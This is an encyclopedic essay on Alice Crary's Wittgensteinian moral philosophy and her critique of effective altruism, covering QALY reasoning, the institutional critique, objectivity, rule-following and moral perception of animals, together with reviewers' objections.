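# Alice Crary's Wittgensteinian ethics and her critique of effective altruism

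## Effective altruism's neutral standpoint and Crary's path to it

Alice Crary is a moral philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York. In *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007) and *Inside Ethics* (2016), she argues that the world has objective moral features and that people need a developed sensibility to see them. Since 2020 she has also criticized effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to seek the most good per unit of money or time. She accuses effective altruists of judging from a neutral standpoint, which sets aside all feeling, attachment and social location. In her view, someone who actually judged this way would miss much that matters morally. Her essays on EA rely largely on other philosophers' arguments, so it is not obvious how far her criticism depends on the ethics of the two books.

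### Origins of the movement

EA took shape in Oxford, where two graduate students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, promised to give away most of their future earnings and then looked for where the money would do the most good. MacAskill promised everything he earned above £20,000 a year. Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, describes how this led to Giving What We Can, an organisation that from 2009 asked people to give at least a tenth of their income. By 2015 it had collected more than $400 million in pledges. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, advised graduates on careers and early on encouraged some to go into banking so that they could donate their salaries. Crary (2021) points out in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that the movement counted animals among the recipients of charity from the start. By 2021 an affiliated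 organisation, Open Philanthropy, was recommending grants of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The name dates from 2011. Most accounts trace the idea to a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk she gave in Delft, Crary (2026) thinks these accounts omit half the history. She points to the online "rationalist" community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, and Ord was active on one of his blogs by 2009. These dates show that the two circles overlapped, but not that EA's central argument came from Yudkowsky's readers. Singer had published his version of it decades earlier.

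Singer asks us to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy our clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that we must do it. A donation of money we would otherwise spend on luxuries could save another child thousands of miles away. If distance makes no moral difference, keeping the money is like walking past the pond. Srinivasan remarks that EA's followers keep the spirit of this argument without having to accept its full conclusion, since they may start with the traditional tithe and live comfortably on the rest.

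The argument draws on consequentialism, a family of moral theories which hold that what is right depends only on the value of what results. Consequentialists can differ over what to assess and what to count as valuable, and they may assess rules, dispositions or whole sets of actions as readily as single acts. Crary says effective altruists have mostly assessed particular actions and valued the kind of well-being that welfare economists measure. Rubenstein (2016), in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, notes that Singer and MacAskill are both utilitarians, consequentialists who equate value with well-being, although both try to persuade people who are not.

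Some defenders deny that EA needs any such theory. Jeff McMahan has called it independent of all theoretical commitments, a claim Crary flatly rejects. But she leaves open whether a non-consequentialist can be an effective altruist. She criticizes the consequentialist outlook that shaped the movement's founding texts and its charity ratings. She also holds that if talk of doing "the most good" is confused, it is confused whoever uses it.

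That outlook adopts what the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", a phrase Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek used as the title of a 2014 book. From this standpoint, nobody's suffering counts for more because of who they are or who sees it. MacAskill applies the idea to his own giving. He visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, a debilitating injury, and hugged the patients. He later decided against giving to the foundation that supports it, because his money could do more elsewhere and it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close. His reasoning has force, since women in a shelter he never visited have the same needs. Srinivasan answers that all our ties, including those to friends and family, begin in such accidents, which come to mean something once a life has formed around them. For her, ethical action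 unavoidably takes place within one's own point of view.

### Counting in QALYs

Some effective altruists compare very different kinds of benefits using a unit from health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in perfect health. *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, a paper on healthcare rationing, explains that the method gives each period of life a weight between 0 (no better than death) and 1 (full health) and multiplies it by the number of years. A treatment's value is the total with it minus the total without it.

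Crary takes her example from MacAskill: should one act to spare ten people the suffering of AIDS, or a hundred people that of severe arthritis? For AIDS, MacAskill's book supplies numbers. A year with the untreated disease is worth 0.5 QALYs and a year on antiretroviral drugs 0.9. For a forty-year-old patient, the drugs improve five years she would have lived anyway and add five more. For arthritis, suppose (these figures are invented) that a treatment lifts a patient from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years and adds nothing to the length of life. Then:

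- AIDS: 10 × [(0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5)] = 10 × 6.5 = 65 QALYs
- Arthritis: 100 × (0.1 × 10) = 100 QALYs

If the two programmes cost the same, the arthritis programme does more good. But if the invented improvement were halved to 0.05, the hundred arthritis patients would gain only 50 QALYs in total, so the money should go to the ten with AIDS.

MacAskill adds that one should consider both the marginal effect, meaning what the next pound or doctor adds, and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened anyway. In his example, a doctor in a poor country saves the equivalent of 300 lives over a forty-year career, but someone else would have saved most of them if she had not taken the post. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to buy malaria nets, at $3,400 per life saved, can expect to save around 580 people over the same period who would otherwise have died.

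The calculation for the two programmes includes only people, years and health weights, so the result is the same whether the ten AIDS patients lack drugs through bad luck or because a government withheld the drugs from people like them. It also leaves out any promise made to the patients and any tie between them and the giver. A defender will say that fairness requires ignoring such ties. MacAskill also allows that effective altruists could add values such as justice or dignity to the calculation, though somebody would then have to decide how much justice is worth a year of health.

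The health weights are also a problem, because figures that go into a supposedly neutral sum depend on whom the researchers ask. Dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Srinivasan suggests that dialysis may be less bad than outsiders think, or so bad that patients forget how much better life was before.

### The institutional critique and the reply to it

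The best-known objection to EA, the institutional critique, comes mostly from economists and political theorists, including Angus Deaton and Emily Clough. These critics argue that EA neglects changes to the social structures that cause suffering. Its methods work best on simple interventions with quick results, so its followers favour bed nets and deworming pills over political campaigns. The critics call this "measurability bias" and argue that it also does harm by hiding the political roots of poverty and weakening the institutions that might address them.

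Crary finds the pattern in the 2019 ratings of Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-affiliated group. Nine organisations received one of its two highest grades, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, while the other two aimed at structural change. The group explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term efforts to change the system. This is good evidence that measurement shapes the ratings, but the list covers only one year and doesn't show whether the campaigners for structural change would have helped more animals.

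Defenders of EA reply that if changing an institution would do more good than handing out bed nets, EA's own principles require its followers to change the institution. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with EA's core commitments. He accepts that, depending on the evidence, effective altruists might even owe most of their time and money to institutional reform. He also argues that they don't reject efforts merely because success is unlikely, since many of them support work against remote threats to human survival. He adds that critics tend to overlook that reform takes a long time and often benefits different people from those a donation could help today. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about the article, the comparison is with a doctor on a battlefield, who should surely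 treat the wounded soldier instead of only protesting against the war.

Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo make a similar case for animal activism. They concede that some effective altruists have relied too heavily on numbers from randomised trials, and they propose to study coordinated action within and across social movements, drawing on history and on social, political and economic theory. They see the institutional critique as internal, a demand that EA live up to its own principles. Others in the movement concede less. A post on its discussion forum, *Measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy*, argues that intuition is a very poor guide to which charities work and that charities differ a hundredfold in effectiveness, so careful measurement lets donors do far more good.

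MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to aim for Parliament. He put the odds of a politically ambitious student on her course becoming an MP at one in thirty, estimated the resources an average MP controls, and arrived at an expected value of £8 million. Srinivasan agrees that nothing in EA's principles forbids it to back even an anti-capitalist revolution, but she wonders how the same calculation would work for a revolutionary. It would have to assign a value and a probability to a world so changed that its inhabitants might be different sorts of people.

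In June 2020 Crary (2020), in *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk to an Oxford student audience, granted that the defenders' replies to the institutional critique succeeded, and she described that critique as the objection least threatening to EA. A year later she called the replies valid only "to some extent", and in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary 2023) she wrote that the rejoinder "falls flat". Her reasoning changed less than her verdict. She has held throughout that EA can absorb any complaint that merely asks it to measure more things, so critics must ask whether measured effects are the right standard at all for judging attempts to change a society's norms. She therefore makes two further objections, which she calls the philosophical and the composite critique. Not every sympathetic reader thought these necessary. *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a post on the widely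 read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, judged the institutional critique the really decisive one.

### Crary's training and texts

Crary had worked on the role of feeling in moral thought for more than twenty years before she wrote about EA, and on Wittgenstein for even longer. Hilary Putnam directed her 1990 undergraduate thesis at Harvard, on Wittgenstein and the sentence "I know I'm in pain". John McDowell directed her dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, "The Role of Feeling in Moral Thought" (1999). Her curriculum vitae also lists a year as research assistant to Stanley Cavell, the Harvard philosopher of ordinary language. She has co-edited a volume on Cavell's work and a volume of his essays, and she edited a collection in honour of Cora Diamond, who reads Wittgenstein with attention to ethics and literature.

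In a note to her 2021 essay, Crary credits Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin with two of the most important twentieth-century attacks on abstract conceptions of reason, and names Cavell, Diamond, McDowell and Putnam as philosophers who developed them further. A Wittgensteinian in this sense doubts that we think best when we set aside our responses and practices, but need not take any moral rules from Wittgenstein.

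Crary's books of 2007 and 2016 set out her ethics but were not aimed at EA. Her path to criticising EA began with animal advocates. At a meeting on animal law and policy in Miami in February 2020, directors of sanctuaries, vegan educators and other activists told her that EA's ratings had cost them funding or had pushed them towards programmes at odds with their missions. Someone proposed a book of letters addressed to an effective altruist. She based her Oxford talk that June on her own letter, and the journal *Radical Philosophy* published the fuller essay, "Against 'Effective Altruism'", in summer 2021. Its notes cite her 2019 article on objectivity in Wittgenstein but neither of the two books.

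The planned collection appeared in 2023 as *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, edited by Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. It includes a foreword by Srinivasan and reprints the 2021 essay. By then Crary had turned her attention to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In 2023 she described it as an outgrowth of EA, but in the Delft talk of April 2026 she reversed the order and put longtermism first. Her other work of 2026 includes an article in the journal *Philosophy* on longtermism and the harms of AI. In March of that year Crary (2026) told the Oxford Union, a debating society, that EA combines the assumptions of mainstream economics with consequentialist ideas, so that acting rightly becomes "securing the biggest return of quantifiable value".

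In criticizing EA, Crary speaks of a "god's eye" morality and of an "Archimedean" or "point-of-viewless" position, and in Delft of an "abstract view-of-the-universe", which reworks Sidgwick. Readers often describe her target as "the view from nowhere", the title of Thomas Nagel's 1986 book, but she does not use that phrase of EA in the 2020 talk, the 2021 essay or the two talks of 2026. The label can mislead because Nagel regards the impersonal view as a real achievement that we have to reconcile with our own perspective, whereas Crary denies that we must leave our own perspective behind to see what is objectively there.

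## Objectivity without a neutral standpoint

When we call an act cruel, we seem both to describe it and to give a reason not to do it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that if cruelty were in the world as weight is, and also gave everyone who noticed it a reason to act, it would be "queer", unlike anything else we know of. He concluded that objective values do not exist. Crary starts *Beyond Moral Judgment* from this argument. She thinks it convinces people only because they already accept a certain picture of objectivity, and that the same picture makes a neutral standpoint seem the best one to judge from.

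According to Grau's *Critical Study of Beyond Moral Judgment, by Alice Crary*, Crary thinks most of Mackie's opponents accept the picture too. Some, such as Richard Boyd and David Brink, defend moral facts but deny that recognising them necessarily motivates us. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, keeps the link with action but does not look for it in objective properties. Crary wants moral qualities that are fully objective and also bear directly on what we should do.

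### Two conceptions of objectivity

Crary rejects the idea that our feelings and other responses obscure the world, and that we therefore see it better the more of them we set aside. She calls the demand that we set them aside the abstraction requirement. To meet it, we would have to survey things from a "maximally abstract (i.e., dispassionate and dehumanized) vantage point". Kirchin quotes this phrase from her in a review that shares the title of her book, *Beyond Moral Judgment*.

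The narrower conception of objectivity includes this requirement, so it excludes everything that depends on subjective responses. Crary objects that it treats two kinds of quality alike. An object has a merely subjective quality only when it actually produces a response in somebody. For example, a white wall at sunset may look pink to someone facing it, and its pinkness consists only in looking that way. A ripe tomato, by contrast, is red even in a closed fridge, because it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Crary calls qualities like the tomato's redness "problematically subjective". We cannot say what redness is without mentioning how things look, but we can still be wrong about a tomato's colour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* contrasts colour with the shape of a square surface, which stays the same however anyone perceives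 it.

The wider conception excludes only what is merely subjective:

| Quality | Example | Narrower conception | Wider conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of anyone's responses | A surface's square shape | Objective | Objective |
| Would produce a response in suitable conditions | A tomato's redness | Not objective | Can be objective |
| Exists only in an actual response | A white wall's pink look at sunset | Not objective | Not objective |

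Crary puts moral qualities in the middle row. An act can be cruel even if nobody present is troubled by it. In a 2018 online discussion of *Inside Ethics*, which opens with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, she explains that she calls something objective if a person who fails to register it is missing something. A colour-blind shopper misses the tomato's redness, but someone who sees the wall at noon misses nothing by not finding it pink. Many readers would call this moral realism, but in an interview quoted in Whereof One Can Speak's blog post *Beyond Moral Judgment by Alice Crary*, she says she deliberately avoids the label because it would probably cause confusion.

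The phrase "suitable conditions" creates a problem for the comparison with colour. We can describe daylight and normal eyesight without using the word "red", but it is hard to describe a suitable judge of cruelty without making moral judgments about the judge. In the Syndicate discussion, the philosopher Avner Baz raised a related objection to *Inside Ethics*, which counts a feature as immediately relevant to action if it tends, in the right circumstances, to invite certain practical attitudes. Baz argued that this must mean either that people usually respond in a certain way, which is a matter for statistics, or that they should. He doubted that anyone could establish a moral "should" in the way one establishes a fact.

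Crary writes of the attitudes that things "merit", which has to mean the attitudes we should have towards them. That makes her account circular, since recognising what merits a moral response requires a moral sensibility. She accepts this, but follows John McDowell in denying that such circles are vicious. Her main reason is that she thinks every kind of thought, including arithmetic, involves them.

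### Why 1002 and not 1004?

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by following the order "add 2". The pupil continues correctly up to 1000 but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he has gone on in the same way. In *Inside Ethics*, a review of Crary's second book, Hacker-Wright reconstructs how Crary uses the example to ask what makes 1002 correct after 1000.

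The pupil's record so far does not settle it. Compare the rule we meant with one he might have picked up:

- Ours: always add 2.
- His: add 2 to any number below 1000, and add 4 from 1000 onwards.

Both rules give the same numbers up to 1000. More practice would not help, because for any stretch of the series, we can write another rule that matches ours to the end of that stretch and differs just after it.

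The teacher might try an explanation, such as "add the same amount each time", but the pupil can agree and say that he did. A formula is a string of signs that somebody has to apply, and a second rule for applying it would need a third rule for applying the second.

Crary also rejects the idea that something in the pupil's head fixes the answer, as the circuits of a calculator do. Here she draws on McDowell, whose essay "Non-cognitivism and rule-following" is reprinted in *The New Wittgenstein* (Crary and Read, 2000). If we knew the mechanism, we could predict what the pupil will write. But a mechanism that produces 1004 may run as smoothly as one that produces 1002, and we would still have to say which of them was adding 2.

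On Crary's reading, we rely on a sense of which similarities matter. We learned to see the step from 1000 to 1002 as the same as the step from 998 to 1000 by practising with other people who see it that way. Under the abstraction requirement, we would have to set such acquired sensitivities aside, and then we would have no basis for choosing 1002 over the pupil's 1004. Yet 1002 is correct. Since even arithmetic, which is about as objective as any thinking we do, fails the abstraction requirement, Crary concludes that we should give it up.

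*Wittgenstein Goes to Frankfurt (and Finds Something Useful to Say)* (Crary, 2018) discusses Amy Allen, who draws a more sceptical lesson from the lack of a neutral standpoint. Allen thinks we can never establish from a neutral position that a social change was progress, so she treats such verdicts as reflections of a particular culture's values. Crary answers that Allen still measures our thinking against a neutral standpoint and finds that it falls short. If we have no coherent idea of what such a standpoint would be, Crary argues, we cannot use it to downgrade the thinking we actually do.

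She admits in the same article that many philosophers will find the argument about rules unconvincing by itself. They think our purest contact with the world comes through the senses, which give us raw input before we apply any concepts. She replies that experience can justify a belief, as seeing rain justifies believing that it is raining, and that something that merely causes a belief cannot justify it. Her case against the abstraction requirement therefore depends on a disputed theory of perception as well as on the argument about rules.

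Hacker-Wright doubts that the argument works against its most determined opponents, eliminative materialists, who hold that our everyday way of talking about minds is a failed theory that science should replace. An eliminative materialist could accept every step above and then discard the notion of a correct continuation. On this view, there are facts about what trained pupils usually write, which a good enough science would predict, but there is no further fact that 1002 is right. Crary thinks that giving up the narrower conception of objectivity removes the motive for this kind of materialism. Hacker-Wright replies that her argument against the narrower conception already assumes that the rule has a content, which people can carry out correctly or incorrectly.

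He is right about the assumption, but discarding it creates problems. The materialist's own predictions depend on calculations, and presumably she wants to call some of those calculations correct. Effective altruists can't discard the assumption at all, since ranking charities by QALYs is pointless unless sums have right answers.

A bigger difficulty for Crary is that moral judgment may differ from arithmetic in whether it needs feelings. Continuing the series takes a sense of similarity that nearly everyone picks up at school, but no compassion, loyalty or anger. Someone could agree that we need this sense to add and still ask moral judges to put their feelings aside. In a note, Crary responds to the objection that values face obstacles that perceptual qualities such as colours do not, calling the idea "suspect". But the rule-following argument at most removes one general reason for assuming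 that feelings can't reveal anything about the world.

Grau accepts Crary's case against the narrower conception of objectivity but asks what makes the wider one a conception of objectivity. In her 2007 book, Crary leaves this to "our ordinary, non-metaphysical ways of finding out how things are". Grau wonders how that works for beauty, since her arguments seem to apply equally well there, yet people ordinarily say that there is no disputing about taste. He also suspects that objectivity comes in degrees. He suggests that Crary's account might be supplemented with Jonathan Dancy's idea of a kind of objectivity that we reach by adding to our first view without discarding any of it. We step back and form a larger view that includes the first one and its relation to the world.

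According to Bäckström's (2016) review of *Inside Ethics*, Crary asks in the book whether qualities can "survive critical scrutiny and establish themselves as authoritative". This is a sensible test, but it works best where the critics already share a sensibility. Wittgenstein's pupil disagrees with everyone who can add, whereas moral disputes often have thoughtful people on both sides, each convinced that the other side is missing something.

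### Moral thought without moral words

Crary's main thesis in *Beyond Moral Judgment* is that we can think morally with any concept. She believes that philosophers usually look for moral thinking in judgments that contain words like "good", "wrong" or "cruel". Grau traces her idea to Iris Murdoch, who said that life is "soaked in the moral", and to Cora Diamond, who denied that moral thought is a separate department of thought. Crary adds an account of the assumptions about language and objectivity that keep other philosophers from agreeing.

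Her argument extends the lesson of the number series to words. In the 2018 article, Crary borrows an example from Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science. Someone teaching English points through an aeroplane window and says "Mount Everest". From the gesture alone, the learner can't tell whether this is the name of that mountain or the word for mountains in general, and so can't tell what would count as using it in the same way. To use any concept in new cases, we need a sense of which similarities between the cases are important. Crary then claims that a person's sense of importance belongs to a practical orientation toward the world, which "cannot help but encode a moral outlook", meaning a view of how best to live or of what matters most in life. So when people draw on that outlook in using a word, they may be thinking morally even if the word isn't obviously a moral one.

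She supports this with her reading of J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things With Words*, according to which sentences do not have fixed literal meanings that we could work out without a feel for how people are using them. She keeps the everyday distinction between literal and figurative speech and rejects only a philosophical theory about it.

Her best illustration comes from Gilbert Ryle's essay on Jane Austen, which compares two sisters in *Pride and Prejudice*. Elizabeth Bennet has a "dangerous cocksureness" in judging people and a proper sense of her own worth. Jane is too diffident, and doesn't resent or even notice it when others take advantage of her. Ryle calls neither sister good or bad, but calling Jane diffident rather than modest implies that she rates herself too low, and to judge that, we need some idea of how much a person should put up with. Readers who learn from Austen to see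 this difference have learned something about how to treat people, including themselves.

### Feeling as part of reasoning

If a sense of importance helps us to use concepts, a change in what strikes us as important can change what we can understand. Crary therefore proposes a wider conception of rationality to go with the wider conception of objectivity. On the narrower conception, a line of thought is rational only if a person can follow it whatever her sensitivities, and arguments are the model for such thought. Crary thinks a novel or a piece of social criticism can also persuade us rationally, by changing how we feel.

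Crary holds that an emotional response can be part of reasoning itself. Suppose a reader has enjoyed Elizabeth's early mockery of Mr Darcy and is embarrassed to find that Elizabeth has badly misjudged him. On Crary's view, the embarrassment can be part of the reader's reasoning, because without it the reader would not fully see what was wrong with judging so confidently. Someone who holds the narrower view can agree that the embarrassment might help by making the reader more careful, but would not count it as part of the reasoning.

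Crary also gives a political example, in which feminists applied the word "harassment" to sexual behaviour that people had regarded as merely annoying. In her view, nobody can see why the word fits without first appreciating how pervasive discrimination against women is. She is interested in how a person may know the statistics on discrimination, which a critic could say are enough, and still not see what they have to do with a remark in the office.

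Propaganda also changes feelings, and Grau asks how Crary would tell rational persuasion from manipulation. She answers in the book that rational persuasion reveals patterns that "enable us to make better sense of our moral lives". Grau reasonably finds little guidance in this, because people who have fallen for propaganda usually believe they now understand things better.

Grau worries about disagreement for a similar reason. Crary allows that each person's grasp of a concept may deepen in its own way. Murdoch, who held a similar view, expected this to lead toward "increasing privacy", and Grau fears that it will make agreement harder. He points instead to a case from Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*. When the United States took over the lands and lives of the Crow, their chief Plenty Coups could no longer use the idea of courage he had grown up with. In Lear's account, he removed much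 that was specific to Crow culture and kept a thinner idea that his people could still live by. If Lear is right, moral progress sometimes comes from abstraction. Crary could accept this, because she rejects only the demand to abstract from all our responses, but *Beyond Moral Judgment* says little about when abstraction helps.

### Doubts about the thesis

Early reviewers mostly liked the book. In a 2007 review titled *Beyond Moral Judgment*, Richter could not easily think of significant flaws in the book and called its conclusions about ethics "only barely debatable". Kirchin also liked it and agreed with Crary about objectivity, but he doubted that the rest of her position follows, because we could accept that only people inside a moral practice can judge whether someone has used "cruel" correctly and still hold that one set of sensitivities guides our moral concepts and a different set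 guides all the others.

This objection succeeds against any attempt to derive the thesis from wider objectivity alone. The sense of similarity that takes us from 1000 to 1002 doesn't look like a view about how to live. Crary needs her further claim that a speaker's sense of importance always encodes a moral outlook, and Grau thinks this claim is too strong. He suggests that we acquire a general capacity for evaluation with language, which includes taste in music as much as morals. He also thinks she blurs the difference between a moral life and a meaningful one by defining a moral outlook as a view of what matters most in life.

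Grau first presented his criticisms in 2008 at an American Philosophical Association session on the book. Crary posted a "Response to Robert Pippin and Christopher Grau" online in May 2011. Grau's article quotes an earlier reply, an email of October 2008, in which she told him she did not mind calling this side of language "evaluative" or "normative", as long as we remember that language on any subject may contribute directly to moral thinking. She gives up very little of her thesis here, since it was always that such cases are possible, but her reply makes it sound more modest than the claim that learning to speak means acquiring a moral outlook.

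Kirchin also complains that Crary never says what makes a concept moral. If her claim that non-moral concepts play a part in moral thought is meant to be surprising, she has to say which concepts those are. He asks whether diffidence is one of them. If it is already a moral concept, Ryle's comparison of the sisters shows only that moral thought uses moral concepts. Grau had hoped for an example like a recipe or a computer manual, but Crary's supposedly non-moral topics include our relations with animals and the relations between siblings, which most people would already consider moral. He notes that Pippin had a similar worry. The novels show that moral thinking can manage without "good" and "cruel", which is worth knowing, but they don't show that it can take place in talk about anything at all.

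Finally, Kirchin suspects that Crary has "invented something of a bogey man". He doubts that many philosophers confine moral life to judgments with obviously moral words, citing the large literature on virtue and character and the revival of interest in Kant's moral psychology. Even consequentialists, he says, write little stories about people with friends and families who feel all sorts of things while deciding what to do. Crary does name opponents in her discussion of objectivity, Korsgaard among them, but Kirchin is right that she doesn't show who holds the narrow view of moral thought. In *Inside Ethics*, according to Syndicate, she uses Singer and Korsgaard to represent the view that the world is morally inert until people bring values to it. Neither has to disagree with her about Jane Bennet, because a philosopher can deny that the world contains moral qualities and still think Jane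 is too diffident for her own good.

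## Moral perception and social position

Singer and Korsgaard disagree about most of moral philosophy, but in *Inside Ethics* Crary groups them together because she thinks both start from the same morally neutral facts. To decide how to treat a caged hen, Singer first asks whether hens can suffer, which is a question for biologists, and then applies the principle that equal suffering deserves equal consideration. Korsgaard traces values to the practical reason of human beings. On both accounts, scientists describe the hen, and moral philosophers have to work with that description. Crary says this puts people and animals "outside ethics". She argues that they are inside it, because we can observe moral characteristics in them, though not from a neutral standpoint.

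### From a dog's behaviour to ethics

Avner Baz reconstructs the core of Crary's argument in the Syndicate symposium on the book. The first four steps below come from his reconstruction, and the fifth draws on her wider conception of objectivity.

1. The behaviour of people and animals expresses what matters to them, so it is more than a mechanical response to stimuli.
2. To understand a piece of behaviour, we need to know what matters to that creature, and for this we need a conception of what matters in the lives of creatures of its kind.
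3. Such a conception is an ethical one.
4. We therefore need an ethical conception to understand behaviour.
5. What we understand in this way can be objective even though a neutral observer would miss it, so people and animals have moral characteristics that we can observe.

Crary calls the fourth step ethical externalism. One of her examples is a psychologist classifying the behaviour of dogs. If a dog whines and wriggles beside an owner who is holding out a treat as a reward for obedience, the dog is probably excited. If the owner is stroking another dog, jealousy is more likely. The movements may be the same in both cases, so to tell excitement from jealousy, the psychologist needs some idea of why an owner's attention matters to dogs.

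The psychologist could write a rule, such as "record jealousy when the dog pushes towards an owner who is attending to a rival". But Crary thinks that deciding what makes another animal a rival again takes an understanding of dogs' lives. Bäckström (2016) asks why, in that case, Crary leaves science outside ethics and sends moral philosophers to literature for their descriptions of animals. Darwin was doing science when he compared a dog bounding and barking on its way to a walk with children who clap their hands for joy. Crary answers that scientists may legitimately set moral concerns aside, whereas novelists should use their moral imagination to the full. This is hard to reconcile with her argument that the psychologist needs an ethical conception to recognise jealousy in a dog.

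### Knowing what matters and not caring

The third step is the weakest. Crary defends it by saying that to recognise a creature's mental states, we must have "at least imaginatively adopted an attitude" towards it as a being that merits concern in some circumstances. Hacker-Wright objects that someone can know what matters to a creature and be indifferent or even hostile to the creature. We can understand that a social animal will suffer without companions, yet still feel no urge to find it any. A good fox trapper, for example, has to know what foxes want and fear, and he uses this knowledge to kill them.

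Because Crary uses the word "imaginatively," she can reply that the trapper can imagine caring about the fox without actually caring. But if imagined concern is enough for understanding foxes, understanding them doesn't give anyone a reason to spare them. Hacker-Wright suggests that mental states may be morally relevant without being moral properties in themselves, and the example of the trapper supports his suggestion.

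Anne-Marie Søndergaard Christensen, another contributor to the symposium, thinks Crary moves too fast from the point of an action to what matters in life, and from there to ethics. There is a point to seasoning food or choosing flattering glasses, and good food and a good appearance matter to people. Yet we can argue about the salt with someone we consider completely depraved, and even take her advice. It is different if she sees no point in responding to a child crying for help in the street. Crary's reply to Christensen doesn't take up this objection. It is mostly about Philippa Foot, whose ethics also starts from what is good for a kind of creature.

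Bäckström adds a case involving wild animals. George and Elizabeth Peckham, who studied wasps around 1900, described one returning to her nest with a caterpillar, "her whole manner betokening joyful triumph". They were delighted, and described her with all the sympathy Crary asks for. But it is unclear what the wasp's triumph gave them reason to do, except perhaps to leave her alone, which might not have been in the caterpillar's interest. Crary's main examples are dogs, horses and other animals that already share our lives, and to which we have duties before we begin to observe them.

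She comes closest to an answer in her exchange with the theologian Stanley Hauerwas, where she says that we can recognise that others' lives matter only if we already attend to them "passionately, or lovingly". This may well be true, and it would explain what the trapper lacks. But he can read a fox's behaviour without this kind of attention, and the argument was supposed to show that reading behaviour already involves ethics.

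### Kinds and individuals

Crary also uses the second step against moral individualism, the view that how we may treat a being depends on its own properties and capacities, not on its kind. Some utilitarians rely on this view to argue against favouring our own species. They say that a severely cognitively disabled person with the same mental abilities as a dog has no greater moral standing than the dog. Crary replies that we understand any human being's behaviour, however impaired the person, in the light of what matters in human life. She concludes that simply being human, or being an animal of some kind, is morally important. She doesn't intend this to lower the standing of animals, and in her reply to Hauerwas she says she wrote the book partly to deny that fully valuing animals conflicts with fully valuing disabled people.

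Crary's examples are wrongs that the victim's capacities don't seem to explain. One comes from the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argues that we can offend against a person's dignity even if that person can't notice. Another comes from a Californian factory farm, where workers pushed sick cattle with a forklift. Crary sees a callousness in this that "wasn't merely a function of causing pain and suffering". An individualist can answer that the cattle presumably suffered a great deal, and that this accounts for most of our horror. To test Crary's claim, we would have to imagine that the cattle were unconscious. Many people would still object, but perhaps because they worry about how such workers will treat the next animal. Crary's discussion of corpses is a better test, because a dead person or dog has no capacities left, and she thinks we can still fail to treat the body as we should.

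She also turns to *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's novel about Charlie, a cognitively disabled man whose intelligence rises sharply after experimental surgery. He comes to see how badly his family and coworkers had treated him. Charlie narrates the novel, so readers see his earlier life from his perspective, and Crary thinks this gives them a truer view of people like him. It probably does, but it is a weak argument against individualism. Even before the operation, Charlie can be lonely and enjoy company, so an individualist already has grounds to condemn the people who mocked him. He also eventually understands the insult, which the people Kittay has in mind never will.

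### Ducks, rabbits and concepts

Baz broadly agrees with the first four steps but thinks Crary supports them with a mistaken theory of perception. According to this theory, conceptualism, concepts are part of perception from the start. On this view, if Crary notices an unfamiliar dog on a walk, she sees a dog without first having to interpret raw impressions. Baz, who draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, objects that this makes it sound as if we see everything as already classified. We can perceive a ball as something to grab or roll before we recognise it as a ball. He thinks animals also respond in this bodily way to what matters to them, so the argument about behaviour would be better without conceptualism.

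Crary replied that Baz had attacked McDowell's version of the theory, which she spends a chapter of the book criticising. She holds a more flexible notion of a concept, on which having concepts depends on capacities to learn and mature. These capacities come in degrees, so small children and some animals may have concepts too. She also insists that she needs the theory to answer philosophers who think our senses give us raw input.

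Both seem to be right about different parts of the argument. The first four steps don't mention concepts, and nothing in Crary's reply shows that they depend on conceptualism. She needs conceptualism for the fifth step, where she has to defend the wider conception of objectivity. The more flexible her notion of a concept becomes, the smaller the disagreement, because a dog that sees a ball as something to chase might have a concept in her sense.

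Crary and Baz also disagree about what Wittgenstein called seeing aspects. His best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing we can see as a duck or a rabbit, although none of its lines change. On Hacker-Wright's account, Crary thinks the rabbit strikes us at once, without inference, because perception already presents things under concepts. Baz draws the opposite lesson, partly from Merleau-Ponty's discussion of a line drawing of a cube, which we can see from above or from below. Someone may know there is a second way to see the cube and still have to wait for it to appear. Baz concludes that what we perceive has a kind of sense that no concept fully captures.

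Crary's reply doesn't deal with aspects directly, but she can accept the cube example and keep her theory. The example shows that having the right concept isn't enough to make us see an aspect, which is compatible with needing the concept of a rabbit to see the drawing as a rabbit.

### Rival perspectives

Nora Hämäläinen, also writing in the Syndicate symposium, compares Crary's disagreement with her opponents to the duck-rabbit drawing. Someone told to look at the ears may see the rabbit, and someone given Tolstoy's story about Strider, an old and mistreated horse, may or may not see that the horse has a moral claim on us. Hämäläinen doubts that argument can achieve much more than this. Baz similarly thinks Crary should have presented the book as an invitation to see animals in a certain way, and Crary answers that it already has that form. The problem is that a thoughtful reader may decline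 the invitation.

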